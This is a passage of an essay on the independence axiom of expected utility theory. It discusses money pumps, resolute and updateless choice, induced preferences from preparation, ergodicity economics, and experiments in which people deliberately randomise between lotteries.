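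Redescribing the outcomes can explain this choice too. If "Atlanta, after a good chance of California" is a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", the couple can prefer it to "Boston, after a good chance of California" and still prefer plain Boston to plain Atlanta. The outcome must record the chance Bob had, and not only that he has no job offer, because he has none in the original choice between Atlanta and Boston either. As with the label for a fair toss, using a single label for "a good chance" leads to predictions that could fail, but if every chance had its own label, the explanation would fit whatever the couple does.

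### Hammond's theorem

Ben's demand for a second toss relied on consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. In 1988 Peter Hammond combined it with a requirement of consistency: someone who decides step by step should end up following the plan she would have picked if she had had to fix every step at the start. (Hammond's own use of "consequentialism" covers this second requirement too, and some writers apply the word only to that.)

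Together these requirements imply independence, as the couple's case shows. If Bob doesn't get the job, only Atlanta and Boston are still possible. Consequentialism requires the couple to choose between them as if California had never been on offer, so they choose Boston. Consistency requires their initial plan to match this choice, so they must plan on Boston, whatever the shared outcome is and however likely it is. The same argument applies to any lotteries X, Y and Z. With some technical assumptions, Hammond's requirements imply all of expected utility theory.

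A couple who plan on Atlanta must therefore either go to Boston after all, which is inconsistent, or go to Atlanta, which violates consequentialism. The theorem does not show why either would be a mistake, so its defenders usually use money pumps to argue that it would be.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for certain, even though she finds each trade acceptable. Gustafsson (2022) adds in *Money-Pump Arguments* that she must know in advance every choice she will face, because losing money to someone who knows more than she does is not a sign of irrationality.

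Suppose the couple's fallback is Boston. They can pay a fee to change it to Atlanta, and if Bob doesn't get the job, they can pay again to change it back. Each fee lowers both partners' utilities by 0.01. A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best without asking whether she will stick to it. A naive couple pay the first fee because the Atlanta plan is worth 0.59 × 0.81 = 0.478 even after the fee, compared with 0.43 for their current plan. If Bob doesn't get the job, they prefer Boston to Atlanta and pay the second fee. They end up with California minus one fee or Boston minus two, when they could have had California or Boston without paying any fees.

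A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and takes it into account now. A sophisticated couple see that they would change back to Boston, so they never pay the first fee. Gustafsson therefore uses a different pump, in which the agent pays at the start. This time the couple already have the Atlanta plan. For a fee, a lawyer will make it binding. If they decline, and Bob doesn't get the job, they can switch to Boston for free. They know they would switch, so declining really means getting the Boston plan, worth 0.43. The binding Atlanta plan is worth 0.478 after the fee, so they pay. Yet they could have had the Atlanta plan for nothing by declining both offers. Whatever happens with the job, they are worse off by the fee. (They would pay up to about 0.045 each.)

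A *resolute* chooser, like Machina's mother, carries out the plan she made at the start. A resolute couple decline the lawyer's offer and then decline Boston.

| Couple | Boston fallback, with fees to change it | Atlanta fallback, with a fee to make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay to change to Atlanta, then pay to change back | Decline the lawyer's offer, then switch to Boston |
| Sophisticated | Keep Boston | Pay the lawyer |
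| Resolute | Pay to change to Atlanta and keep it | Decline the lawyer's offer and keep Atlanta |

The essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) originally counted both sophisticated and resolute choosers as safe from money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a reply that a sophisticated chooser can still pay for what she could have kept for free, and the essay now includes a correction.

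People who choose A and D in Allais's problem also face a pump. In an argument that Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, traces back to Howard Raiffa, a coin decides whether the agent will choose between A and B or between C and D. Because she strictly prefers A and D, she would pay a small fee to get each of them. But before the coin lands, a plan to take A and D gives her a 5% chance of 500 million, a 50% chance of 100 million and a 45% chance of nothing. A plan to take B and C gives her exactly the same odds. If she acts on her preferences, she pays a fee for odds she could have had for free. (The argument treats the coin and the later draw as equivalent to a single draw.)

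The lawyer's offer rules out only outright reversals like the couple's. Someone who prefers Boston to Atlanta but is indifferent between the two plans also violates the usual form of independence, but a money pump works against her only if we also assume completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle. Gustafsson notes that a ban on outright reversals does not yield expected utility theory, even when combined with the other axioms.

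Gustafsson doesn't think it matters that couples rarely meet such lawyers. He assumes that if an agent's preferences would force her to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, since otherwise whether she is rational would depend on luck.

### Whether the couple can keep to the plan

A resolute couple avoid both money pumps, so the case against them depends on whether resolute choice is rational. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all six as answers to money pumps.

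He thinks it would be irrational for the couple to go to Atlanta while preferring Boston, because they would be acting against their all-things-considered preference. If they instead change their preferences so that they want Atlanta, he says the money pump has succeeded, because they had to give up their original preferences to escape it. If the plan makes them unable to switch, they have an option that the example did not include, and we can attach a cost to using it. Any second-order desire to be steadfast should already be part of their overall preference. A policy of keeping to a plan unless they prefer something else doesn't help, because they do prefer Boston.

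One remaining possibility is that the outcomes include whether the couple kept to their plan. Gustafsson objects that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it have gone. He also thinks it irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether one has been exploited, because by then the loss is a sunk cost. These objections don't clearly apply to Alice and Bob. They care that Bob had a good chance, and would care even if they had never made a plan or met an exploiter.

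*On The Independence Axiom* answers Gustafsson differently. If an agent's preferences are always about the whole course of events, she doesn't have to act against them or change them when she reaches a later step, because they were never about the remaining options alone. This reply is consistent, but it rejects Gustafsson's assumption that only what the agent can still reach should matter to her choice, and she needs a reason to reject it.

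Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, looks for such a reason in the agent's goals. Her example is Frieda, who prefers Allais's option D to C. Frieda first faces a draw with an 89% chance of leaving her with nothing. Otherwise, she chooses between the middle prize for sure and a 10/11 chance of the top prize. She knows she would then take the sure prize, which would amount to choosing C, so she pays a small sum at the start to bind herself to D.

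Thoma argues that Frieda's critics cannot show both that she made a mistake and that she must adopt independence. If Frieda's attitudes to lotteries are among her ultimate ends, each of her choices serves her ends, so nobody can show that paying was a mistake. If her only ends are outcomes, paying was a mistake, since it left her with less money however the draw went. But then she didn't have to act on her preference for the sure prize, because a reasonable gamble may serve the same ends just as well. She could have refused to pay and later taken the gamble, as McClennen's resolute chooser would. Others, such as Teddy Seidenfeld, reply that this plan isn't available to someone who knows she won't follow it. Thoma answers that it is unavailable only because Frieda insists on acting on her preference at each step, and that this insistence needs its own defence.

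Thoma's argument helps the couple less than it helps Frieda. When Frieda keeps to her plan, she turns down a sure prize for a gamble, and it is unclear which serves her ends better. The couple, in keeping to theirs, choose Atlanta over Boston when they could have either city for certain. If the outcomes are just cities, they are choosing the one they like less, and Thoma accepts that acting against a preference between outcomes seems irrational. To defend the couple, we have to say that Atlanta is not the worse outcome for them once Bob has had his chance.

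### What counts as a loss

We have to describe the outcomes before we can tell whether the couple have lost anything, so a money pump cannot settle which description is right. The objection was that they paid the lawyer for a plan they could have had for free, which is true only if the two versions of the plan are the same apart from the fee. If a binding contract spares them a week of arguments about Boston, they paid for something the free plan lacked.

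The fair chance matters even more. Suppose the couple think that, once Bob has had a good chance of California, moving to Atlanta is better than moving to Boston. Then they know they would turn down Boston later, so they have no reason to pay the lawyer, and the money pump never starts.

Gustafsson recognises that the argument needs a limit on how finely outcomes can be described, since otherwise a fine enough description would excuse any series of trades. He treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. On this rule, the pump works against the couple only if it is irrational for them to care about the chance Bob had, so using the pump to show that this is irrational would be circular.

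### Policies chosen in advance

In Garrabrant's variation, where the job disappears overnight, the couple have no plan to be resolute about. They are *updateless*, meaning they now follow the policy that would have been best before they learned about the job. An updateless agent can use new information to decide which part of the policy applies, but she still cares about the possibilities that information has ruled out.

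Garrabrant believes that this undermines expected utility theory. In a comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, he writes that every argument for utility he knows assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". The essay treats this assumption as formally the same as independence, and concludes that agents who still care about those worlds may violate the axiom without being exploitable. Its main example is betting for long-run growth.

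A reader of the essay thinks updateless agents only seem to violate the axiom when we look at single actions, and that they satisfy independence when they choose between policies. This is right about many updateless agents. The replies to *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Wei Dai, 2009) discuss a puzzle in which someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. So an updateless agent who simply maximises expected money pays $100 on heads and gets nothing for it. Her choice on heads depends on what would have happened on tails, but this doesn't violate independence, because the two policies differ on tails as well and so have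 no shared part.

The couple's two plans do have a shared part, since both lead to California if Bob gets the job. Choosing policies in advance does not remove this violation. Nor does it cause it. If an updateless couple maximise a weighted sum in which Bob counts three times as much as Alice, Boston beats Atlanta by 1.4 to 1.3 on its own and by 3.08 to 3.06 as a fallback. They plan on Boston and go there. The multiplication of expected utilities makes Garrabrant's couple plan on Atlanta, and updatelessness only explains why they don't change their minds. (We could say that each policy is an outcome in its own right, but then any ranking of policies would satisfy the axiom.)

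Wei Dai's own example is about uncertainty over where, or who, one is. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. If exactly one of them works and you don't know which, pressing C guarantees success, while A and B each succeed half the time. (Your copy, who is in the same position, presses the same button.)

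From your point of view, C looks like a coin toss between the two vaccines, and you prefer it to either one, much as Machina's mother prefers her toss. But both vaccinations actually happen, so C isn't a mixture. The argument for independence was that outcomes on different branches can't complement each other, but here they can, like a left and a right shoe. If you define each outcome as what happens to both of you, the violation disappears. As Wei Dai notes, the chance that you are the original then no longer affects the decision.

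Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, replied that independence is only an approximation for every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two agents will exist. Each could produce 10 units of what it values itself or 15 units of what the other values. Before the toss, each can expect 5 units if both serve themselves and 7.5 if they serve each other. A sceptical reader objected that once the coin has landed, nothing an agent does can bring it a gain in the other world. Even if the trade makes sense, it doesn't violate independence, since each agent is maximising its expected utility as seen from before the toss. A violation would require something more, such as multiplying the two agents' utilities together. Wei Dai suggested in the same discussion that agents who traded on a large scale might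 adopt shared preferences that don't maximise expected utility.

The couple's plan looks like a trade of this sort. Alice gives up Atlanta if Bob gets the job, and Bob gives up Boston if he doesn't. But the terms depend on when they are assumed to have agreed. Suppose Bob's chance of an offer was only 10% before a successful interview raised it to 80%. Judged from before the interview, the Boston plan scores 0.185 and the Atlanta plan about 0.181, so an updateless couple who look back that far should move to Boston. If they look back only to the day after the interview, they should move to Atlanta, and the geometric rule doesn't specify how far back to look.

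## Prizes that must be prepared for before the draw

Alice and Bob's plan changed with the fallback because they wanted to be fair to each other. A person choosing only for herself can show the same kind of reversal if she has to prepare for a prize before she knows which one she will get. In the forum post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, the user kilobug prefers a trip to Ecuador to a new laptop, and the laptop to a trip to Iceland. Independence therefore requires kilobug to prefer an even chance of Ecuador or the laptop to an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland. But kilobug would choose the gamble between the two trips, because a trip is then certain and it would make sense to book time off work and apply for a passport before the draw.

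In a later reply, kilobug gives numbers for a similar case. A trip around the world is worth $2,000 but requires $100 of paperwork, and driving lessons are worth $1,850. If both are certain, the trip is the better choice, at a net $1,900. If a coin toss decides whether kilobug gets the chosen prize or nothing, and the paperwork must be done before the toss, the trip is worth 0.5 × 2,000 − 100 = $900 and the lessons are worth $925. The lessons are better whenever the chance of getting the prize is below two thirds. If the paperwork could be done after the toss, the trip would again be better, at $950 to $925.

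Other users replied that "a trip to Ecuador" is not an outcome, because it doesn't specify whether the traveller has prepared. One of them, benelliott, split each prize into two outcomes, one with preparation and one without, and found no violation of the axiom in kilobug's preferences.

### One suitcase

For example, a trip to Ecuador or Iceland is worth 10 to a traveller if she has packed for it and 4 if she hasn't, and she can pack for only one destination. A laptop is worth 8 to her whichever she packs for.

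| Option | Packed for Ecuador | Packed for Iceland | Packs after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador for sure | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Laptop for sure | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Even chance of Ecuador or Iceland | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Even chance of the laptop or Iceland | 6 | 9 | 9 |

If she has to pack before the draw, she packs for whichever trip makes her option worth more. She values Ecuador at 10 and the laptop at 8, so she prefers Ecuador. When each is combined with a half chance of Iceland, the laptop option is worth 9 and the Ecuador option 7, because with the laptop option she can pack for Iceland and lose nothing if she gets the laptop. If the outcomes are just the three prizes, her preferences violate independence. They also violate stochastic dominance, so Buchak's theory cannot accommodate them either.

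Her preference doesn't reverse within any column of the table. If she has packed for Ecuador, she prefers the Ecuador side both times, and if she has packed for Iceland, she prefers the laptop side both times. She reverses only because she packs differently for different options. If the draw comes before packing, she prefers Ecuador by 10 to 8 on its own and by 10 to 9 in the mixture.

Describing the outcomes as "Iceland, packed for" and "Iceland, not packed for" removes the violation. A traveller who might go to Ecuador or Iceland can't pack for both, so her option is not a mixture of the two well-prepared trips. She could get that mixture, which would be worth 10, only if she learned the result of the draw before packing.

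### Preferences that depend on a plan

The same thing can happen whenever someone has to act between choosing a lottery and learning its result. Suppose she can take any of several actions a, and u(x, a) is the utility of getting prize x after taking action a. The most she can get from a lottery L is

V(L) = the largest value, over all actions a, of p₁u(x₁, a) + … + pₙu(xₙ, a).

For a fixed action, this is ordinary expected utility. But the best action can change with the lottery, so V need not satisfy independence, even though the agent maximises expected utility over complete histories, which include her action. Economists worked on this problem long before the forum post. In *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972) studied people who must decide how much to consume before a lottery is resolved. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) takes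 it as established that the utility of such a lottery differs from its expected utility. Preferences like those given by V are called *induced* preferences, the term Machina (1984) uses in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*.

Under induced preferences, a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its parts, which limits how these preferences can violate independence. Under any single plan, the mixture is worth the weighted average of its parts' values under that plan. Each part on its own is worth at least as much as it is under that plan, because the agent can choose the best plan for it. A need to prepare therefore cannot explain why Machina's mother prefers a coin toss to either sure gift.

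The need to prepare can explain Allais's choices if the prize comes late enough. Suppose the draw is a year away and the chooser can sign a contract for a house today. Her utilities for nothing, 100 million and 500 million are again 0, 10 and 13. Signing adds 1 if she wins anything and subtracts 50 if she wins nothing. She would sign if she had A, which is then worth 11, or B, which is then worth 10.69. She wouldn't sign with C or D, which are worth 1.1 and 1.3. So she chooses A and D. If the draw is today and she can sign afterwards, she chooses B and D instead, because B beats A by 11.19 to 11 and D beats C by 1.4 to 1.21. In the forum discussion, kilobug also used the value of certainty to defend Allais's choices, and benelliott objected that the certainty probably lasts only a few seconds, with no other decisions to make in that time. The objection is right for prizes that are paid at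 once, but not when the draw is a year away.

### Wanting the news early or late

People may also care when they learn a result even if they can't act on it. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for preferences that depend on when a lottery's uncertainty resolves.

In a simple model of this kind, a prize arrives next year and is worth 10 or 0 with equal chances. If the draw is also next year, the agent expects 5 in the meantime. If the draw is today, she spends the year expecting either 10 or 0. Suppose she values each situation by the square of what she expects while waiting. An early draw is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and a late one 25, so she wants to know now. If she uses the square root instead, the late draw is worth about 2.24 and the early one 1.58, so she would rather wait. Both versions of the agent satisfy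 independence among lotteries that are all drawn on the same date. They reject the reduction of compound lotteries, because they treat a draw today and a draw next year as different even at the same odds.

If someone prefers early news, it is hard to tell whether she wants to plan or just dislikes suspense. A preference for late news is easier to interpret, because someone who learns the result early can still do whatever she would have done without it. Planning therefore never gives her a reason to wait, so if she would pay to delay the news, she must care about the news itself.

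Experiments with money don't separate the two motives well, because a person who learns today that she will be paid next month can start spending today. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) therefore used lotteries over work on a task and time watching YouTube, both of which participants consumed during the experiment. Participants chose from lists of lotteries that differed in when they would learn the result, and their choices had real consequences. Once they knew the result, they could no longer change what they would consume. Anyone who gave something up to find out sooner therefore did so because they wanted to know, not because knowing would help them plan.

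Attitudes to news may be connected to Allais's paradox. The economist David Dillenberger starts from experimental evidence that people are more averse to a risk when they see it resolve gradually. He proves that, within a class of preferences that depart from expected utility, people always prefer a compound lottery to be resolved in a single stage if and only if their preferences over one-stage lotteries have a property associated with Allais's choices. The need to plan would not make anyone prefer to hear everything at the end, since partial news along the way can only help a planner.

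### Checking the suitcase

Few people object to counting "Iceland, packed for" and "Iceland, not packed for" as different outcomes. The difference is physical, and anyone can check it by opening the suitcase. In a footnote, *On The Independence Axiom* objects that the axiom becomes unfalsifiable if theorists can add any feeling or circumstance to an outcome, and says it targets the axiom as applied to tangible things such as money and consumption. Warm clothes in Iceland are consumption, so even a critic of redescription should accept the distinction.

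benelliott stressed that the new outcome is "Ecuador, when you prepare", not "Ecuador, when you were sure of getting a trip". Like "lemonade in hot weather", a prepared trip to Ecuador can result from many different lotteries, so its utility helps to predict other choices. The second label would tie the outcome to the lottery it came from, like "£10, won in the toss".

Holding the draw before the traveller packs would test whether preparation explains her choices, but it would also shorten the suspense. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the draw after packing and letting her take a second suitcase. The value of an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland then rises from 7 to 10, while the option with the laptop stays at 9, so the reversal should disappear even though she learns the result no earlier. The experimenter could also hold the draw early but keep the result in a sealed envelope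 until she has packed. If preparation explains her choices, they should be the same as when the draw is held after packing.

kilobug was not satisfied by these replies. If an outcome is a complete history, it includes the chooser's memory of what else was on offer, so no two choices ever share an outcome and the axiom has nothing to apply to. benelliott accepted this and compared the axiom to geometry, which is useful even though no desk has a perfectly straight edge. A modeller treats two outcomes as the same when the difference is too small to affect the decision. As a rule of thumb, benelliott suggested ignoring the prizes that someone didn't win, unless there was a long gap before the draw in which she had other decisions to make. kilobug also complained that real choices allow so many degrees of preparation that the list of outcomes could become unmanageable. That is a real cost of using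 the theory, though it doesn't make the axiom false.

### Money that will be staked again

The value of a sum of money can depend on what its owner does with it next. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) describes a gambler whose wealth rises by 50% each time a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% each time it lands tails. Her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If she starts with £100 and gets 50 heads and 50 tails, she ends up with 52 pence. Her expected wealth after 100 rounds is more than £13,000 because a few extremely lucky sequences pull up the average.

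She can do better by staking only part of her wealth. If she bets a quarter of it each time, a head multiplies her wealth by 1.125 and a tail by 0.9, so a head and a tail together leave her 1.25% richer. After 50 of each she has about £186. Betting a quarter gives the fastest long-run growth. This rule for choosing the stake, the *Kelly criterion*, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, and over many rounds the average of the added terms approaches its expected value.

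A bettor who maximises expected log wealth, as in Kelly betting, satisfies independence because the logarithm is one possible utility function. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) notes that critics of Kelly betting mainly objected to the idea that all investors should bet this way, since some tolerate less risk than others.

*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares maximizing growth with maximizing expected utility for an investor who divides her wealth between a share fund and a safe asset. Let μ be the fund's expected return, r the safe return and σ the fund's volatility. Her wealth grows fastest if she puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of it in the fund. Under expected utility with a commonly used family of utility functions, the fraction is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures her aversion to risk. With returns of 7% and 2% and a volatility of 20%, an investor who maximizes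 growth puts 125% of her wealth in the fund, borrowing the extra 25%, while an expected-utility investor with γ = 2 puts in 62.5%. The two rules agree only when γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility.

### When the conditions change

*Ergodicity economics*, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, derives the utility function from the way wealth changes over time. A quantity is *ergodic*, in the programme's sense, if its expected value equals its average over a long time. Peters and Adamou look for a function of wealth whose changes have this property, and show that maximising its expected value also maximises long-run growth. When gains and losses are percentages of wealth, the function is the logarithm. When they are fixed sums, it is wealth itself, so the agent is neutral towards risk. When they grow with the square root of wealth, it is the square-root utility that Gabriel Cramer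 proposed in 1728. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) takes the same approach and treats risk aversion as optimal behaviour, given a person's wealth and how it grows, rather than as a matter of psychology.

*On The Independence Axiom* claims on this basis that a growth bettor violates independence. Suppose she has £100 and can take an even chance of gaining £50 or losing £40. If the gamble will be repeated with the same percentages of her wealth at stake, she refuses it. If it will be repeated with the same amounts in pounds, she accepts, because she gains £5 a round on average. The essay argues that the axiom forbids a utility function that depends on context in this way, and that the bettor escapes money pumps because she is resolute.

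But the axiom rules out reversing a preference when a part shared by two lotteries changes, and here only what will happen to the money afterwards has changed. An ordinary expected utility maximiser who cares only about the logarithm of her final wealth can respond in the same way. If £100 is all she has, the gamble gives her an expected log of 4.55, against 4.61 for refusing, so she refuses. If she will also receive £10,000 next week, the figures are 9.2208 and 9.2203, so she accepts. Her utility function is the same in both cases, but winning £50 leaves her with a different final wealth in each.

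When bets are for fixed sums, Peters and Adamou's rule makes the growth bettor neutral towards risk however high the stakes, whereas someone with logarithmic utility would still refuse to risk everything she has for an average gain of £5. To describe the growth bettor with a single utility function, a modeller has to include in the outcome how the money will be staked next, as in "£150, to be staked again in percentages". This is reasonable for the same reason that mentioning the suitcase is.

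A real test of independence needs a mixture, and in the discussion below the essay, its author proposes one. Two options share a branch on which wealth grows either by percentages or by fixed sums, and this branch determines which utility function the agent applies to everything, including the branch where the options differ. This would violate independence, but Peters and Adamou's theory of growth doesn't support this example, because the theory requires a long-run growth rate that doesn't depend on where the process starts. If a single toss decides which process the agent will follow for good, her growth rate depends on the toss, and the theory gives the combination no value. One reader concludes that the theory violates completeness, and is unsure whether it also violates independence. If there is a new toss every round, the agent passes through both branches and carries her winnings between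 them, so the branches no longer exclude each other and the option isn't a mixture.

The essay makes a similar mistake about safety nets. It argues that an agent can afford to take more risk on one branch if the shared branch pays €10 million than if it pays €5. But an agent who loses her gamble doesn't have the €10 million, because that money was on the other branch. Another reader points out that people do the opposite in Allais's problem, choosing the safer option when the shared branch pays a fortune.

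Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience, partly because he thinks it has produced few testable predictions. Peters and Adamou predict that people's apparent utility functions will change when the way their wealth grows changes, and they report that experiments support this. Toda notes that one of the experiments, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), has attracted criticism. Even a clear result would not be evidence against independence, since anyone who cares about her future wealth should respond to a change in how it grows.

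### When the date of payment is uncertain

The case for a violation is stronger when payments arrive at uncertain times. According to *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021), no transformation of wealth makes maximising growth equivalent to maximising expected utility in this case. Suppose a bettor receives £100 after either one year or three, with equal chances, and plays again as soon as she is paid. Over many rounds she is paid every two years on average, so she earns £50 a year. Her expected yearly rate for a single round is higher, at (100 + 33.33)/2 = £66.67.

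If every payment is £100, she prefers the offer with the shorter average wait, and this preference satisfies independence. Her preferences can violate independence if the payments differ. The table shows what she earns from repeating each offer.

| Offer | Average payment | Average wait | Earnings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 after one year | £100 | 1 year | £100 |
| £220 after two years | £220 | 2 years | £110 |
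| Even chance of £100 after one year or £400 after one year | £250 | 1 year | £250 |
| Even chance of £220 after two years or £400 after one year | £310 | 1.5 years | £207 |

She prefers the £220 to the £100 when they are offered on their own, but chooses the gamble containing the £100 when each is mixed with a 50% chance of £400. If an outcome is defined as a payment and a waiting time, these choices violate the independence axiom.

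This is because waiting delays the next round, and she loses more from a year's delay when each round might pay £400. Since she plays repeatedly, she also collects the prizes from both branches in the long run. An experimenter could test this explanation by starting a new round every year, whether or not the last one has paid out. She would then lose nothing by waiting, so she should take the £220 side both times.

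## People who let a coin decide

The mother in Machina's example tosses a coin to be fair to her children, and the geometric rule favours mixtures for a similar reason. But many people also randomise between lotteries or gift vouchers that only they will receive, and neither fairness to others nor a need to prepare can explain that.

Expected utility theory allows someone to let a coin decide only when the two options are equally good. As with Abby and Ben, a strict preference for the toss violates independence. It also violates a weaker axiom, *betweenness*, which requires only that a mixture of two lotteries rank between them. Someone who is indifferent may toss a coin for free, but she shouldn't pay for it, because the toss minus a fee is worse than either option. If she chooses between a fixed gamble and larger and larger sums of money, she can be indifferent at only one sum.

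### The same question three times in a row

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery had four equally likely prizes, in tokens worth 5 cents each. In "hard" questions, neither option was clearly better. For example, one lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the other 16, 16, 94 or 94. The students first answered ten questions several times each, with other questions in between, without being told that any would repeat. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, this time knowing about the repeats in advance. One randomly selected round from these two parts determined their payment.

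When repeats of a question were far apart, 90% of students changed at least one answer, compared with 71% when the repeats were in a row. Nearly all the changes were on hard questions. On these, the median student took 7 seconds over the first of three consecutive answers and 2 seconds over each of the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. In a follow-up with prizes ten times as large, 13 of 26 students gave different answers to the same hard question.

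Someone may change her answers without wanting a mixture. If one of three answers is picked at random to count, choosing A twice and B once gives her a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B, but she may not have intended that. Her taste for risk may shift, so that she strictly prefers A on some occasions and B on others, and would turn down a coin toss every time. Or she may make mistakes. Agranov and Ortoleva think tastes are unlikely to shift between identical questions asked seconds apart, but they accept that their data can't rule it out.

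The better evidence comes from a version of each question in which students could pay one token to have the computer toss a coin between the lotteries, which 29% of them did at least once. Shifting tastes cannot explain this, because an expected utility maximiser does better by taking one of the lotteries, whatever her tastes at that moment. Mistakes could explain some of it, but 24% of students paid for the coin in a hard question and only 4% in a question where one lottery stochastically dominated the other.

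### Choosing the odds

Other experimenters have let people choose mixtures directly. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, gave 144 students a slider for mixing two lotteries with possible prizes of $2, $10 and $30. Over 79 tasks, students chose a mixture 45% of the time, and 136 did so at least once. A failure to reduce compound lotteries can't explain this, because a pie chart showed the odds of each mixture as a single draw as students moved the slider.

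Most students (131) also mixed at two or more different rates of exchange between the lotteries, which expected utility rules out. Suppose a student mixes a sure $10 with a lottery that pays $30 with a 40% chance and $2 otherwise. Under expected utility, she must be indifferent between them, so if the utilities of $2 and $30 are 0 and 1, the utility of $10 is 0.4. If she also mixes a sure $10 with a 50% chance of $30 (and $2 otherwise), the utility of $10 would also have to be 0.5.

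Only one of the 144 students made choices that fitted expected utility theory exactly. An exact fit is a strict standard, since one slip in 79 tasks is enough to fail, and only 14 students' choices fitted any stable ranking that respects stochastic dominance. But 141 students came closer to such a ranking than 95% of simulated people who moved the slider at random.

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) measured how much two options can differ in value before people stop randomising between them. Each row of a list paired an even chance of $20 or nothing with a sure sum that rose from row to row, and participants could choose either option or set the odds of getting each. Someone who is indifferent at $8 should take the gamble at $7 and the money at $9. On average, participants randomised at every sum from $5.30 to $11.90. For 73% of them, the range went above $10, where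 the sure sum exceeds the gamble's average payoff.

### University applications in Germany

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, looked for the same behaviour in a more important decision. Applicants for medicine and some related subjects in Germany go through a central clearinghouse, which fills places in stages. An early stage gives up to 20% of places to applicants with the best school grades, and the last stage fills at least 60%, also largely by grades. Applicants rank universities separately for each stage and submit all the rankings together. Someone who ranks Heidelberg above Berlin for one stage and below it for the other leaves the result partly to chance, because she doesn't know which ranking will get her a place.

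Of 224,016 first-time applicants, 64% submitted different lists for these two stages. Many had good reasons. A place from the early stage is final, so it can be better to keep that list short and wait. Universities at that stage also consider everyone who ranked them first before anyone who ranked them second, so it can help to leave out a university where the applicant has no realistic chance. An applicant who is certain of an early place has no reason to take care over the later list.

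Dwenger and colleagues therefore kept only applicants with top grades who could have got into the relevant university the year before, but not so easily that the later list was irrelevant. Of the 8,508 who remained, 14% still submitted different lists. In about a quarter of these cases, the lists first differed because a university was missing from the early one, not because the order changed. Dwenger and colleagues estimate that at least a fifth of the applicants who contradicted themselves ended up at a university they liked less than one they could have attended.

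Nobody saw these applicants toss a coin, so this conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations. In 2014, Dwenger and colleagues could not rule out one of these, that the applicants had misunderstood a complicated system. The published version, *Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018), reports that a survey of applicants confirmed that the randomness was intentional.

### Ties and mistakes

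People who toss a coin because they are indifferent violate no axiom, but indifference seems to explain few of these choices. A small improvement to one option should be enough to make an indifferent person choose it, and such a person should not pay a fee or randomise over a range of $6.60. Changed answers also did not cluster where the options were closest in average value. In Agranov and Ortoleva's first experiment, 48% of students varied their answers to the question quoted above, in which the averages differ by 7 tokens, and only 38% did when the averages were equal. Two coders agreed on the reasons of 52 students who had changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row. One had been indifferent, 6 had changed their minds and 41 had varied their answers on purpose, mostly to spread their risk.

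Dwenger and colleagues found further evidence that people randomize on purpose in a classroom experiment. Students chose twice between a €19 Starbucks voucher and a package of €14 for Starbucks and €10 for Amazon. The first choice had a 60% chance of counting and the second a 40% chance. In a separate group who chose only once, 81% took the package. Among those who chose twice, only 64% took it the second time. If tastes merely fluctuated, the two figures should have been about the same, so some students seem to have used their second choice to offset their first.

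Someone who randomises deliberately may still be making a mistake. If she would stop once she saw her situation clearly, her preferences may satisfy every axiom. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen tested this in *Stable Randomization* by asking 84 students to make each choice twenty times on one screen, knowing that only one of the twenty would count. In some questions one bet was plainly better, such as a 75% rather than a 25% chance of winning $25, with $5 otherwise. Yet 64% of students chose each bet at least three times out of twenty in one or more of these questions. Some may have thought the worse bet was "due" to win, but students mixed about as much when a single draw settled all twenty bets.

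A new group of 93 students made the choices one at a time and learned after each whether it counted. Only 41% of them mixed when one bet was plainly better, and the figure stayed low (45%) when they went back to making twenty choices at once. Mixing between a risky bet and a sure $15 did not fall significantly. So people who mix in a plainly worse bet are often making a mistake they can learn to avoid, but this explanation works much less well when neither option is clearly better.

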